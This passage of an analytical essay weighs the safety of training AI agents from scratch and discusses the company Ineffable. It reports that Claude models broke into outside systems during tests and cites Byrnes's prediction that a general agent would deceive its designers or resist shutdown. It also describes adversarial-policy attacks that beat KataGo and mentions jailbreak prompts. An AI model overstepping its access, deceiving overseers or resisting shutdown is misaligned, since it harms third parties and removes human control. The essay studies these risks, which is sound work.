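His claim that imitation can't go far looks weaker than it did in February 2026, because models that started from human text have since settled famous open problems in mathematics. That success may be largely due to RL, which would fit his argument, and solving problems that people posed is still a smaller achievement than inventing whole sciences. But even if his critics are right about character training, their argument supports pretraining, because an agent trained from scratch has no human-like character for its developers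 to preserve.

### What Ineffable has said about safety

Ineffable appears to have published no safety plan. Silver has endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. While at DeepMind, he said on the company's podcast that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being could respond to "distress signals" before it made too many paperclips. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers, and that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research.

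Among the company's backers, Huang and Lin describe its mission as making "first contact with superintelligence" but don't discuss how people would control what it builds. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that invested in the company, doesn't discuss this either. *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), from Lightspeed, another investor, praises research that has "progressively stripped human priors from AI". According to Byrnes, language models are fairly considerate because of those priors.

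Kahn reported the roles of the six cofounders hired by September, and none is in safety. The company declined to comment beyond confirming the hires. Investment announcements and job titles are weak evidence, since a young company may be doing safety work it hasn't announced. But the company's approach removes the restraint that comes from human text, so it has more need than most to explain what would replace that restraint.

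### How a superhuman Go program loses

Silver and Sutton expect experience to correct an agent's mistakes. Self-play in Go is a good test of this expectation, because the reward is exact and the experience is almost unlimited. KataGo, an open-source program, learned mainly by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with about 14% as much computation.

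Ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker, but it beat KataGo by luring the program into building a ring of stones, then surrounding the ring to capture it. KataGo didn't recognise the danger until it was too late to escape. Longer search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of games when it examined 10 million positions per move. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

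Self-play had not exposed the weakness because KataGo's opponents were versions of itself, which rarely set this trap and presumably shared the same blind spot. KataGo's developers then added examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
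|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

The defences worked better against the attacks they were designed for, but most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring of stones. If developers can't reliably remove one known flaw from a program that plays a single board game, trial and error looks like a poor way to guarantee that a general agent is robust. However, language models have comparable weaknesses, since users keep finding prompts that get around their safety training. The KataGo results are evidence against relying on self-play for robustness, but they aren't evidence that pretraining would provide it.

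### From games to a general agent

The game results show that RL finds gaps between a reward and what its designers meant, and that a highly skilled agent can still have a wrong goal or a basic blind spot. They don't show how often this happens, because researchers publish the striking cases. None of these agents deceived its designers or resisted being switched off, and the *CoastRunners* agent had no concept of a designer. Byrnes predicts that a general agent would do such things, based on reasoning about what a good planner would do. No agent trained from scratch has yet been capable enough to test this prediction.

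The game results also include no comparison with pretrained agents of equal ability. Pretrained models given heavy RL also pursue tasks recklessly, as Anthropic found in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) after Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Pretraining on human text therefore doesn't prevent this kind of failure, though it may make such failures rarer or easier to correct.

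A fair test would give the same tasks and rewards to two equally capable agents, only one of them pretrained, and count how often each caused harm that the reward didn't penalise. Researchers could run a small version now in simulated households containing valuables that the agents could damage without losing reward. This would measure carelessness well, but it would provide little evidence about deception unless the agents could also gain by misleading their human supervisors.

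Until somebody builds a capable general agent from scratch, the shift to language models seems somewhat lucky for safety. People can tell a pretrained model what they want, and pretraining gives it some information about what they would object to. This advantage may shrink as laboratories use more RL. Narrow systems such as AlphaTensor don't need information about people to be safe.
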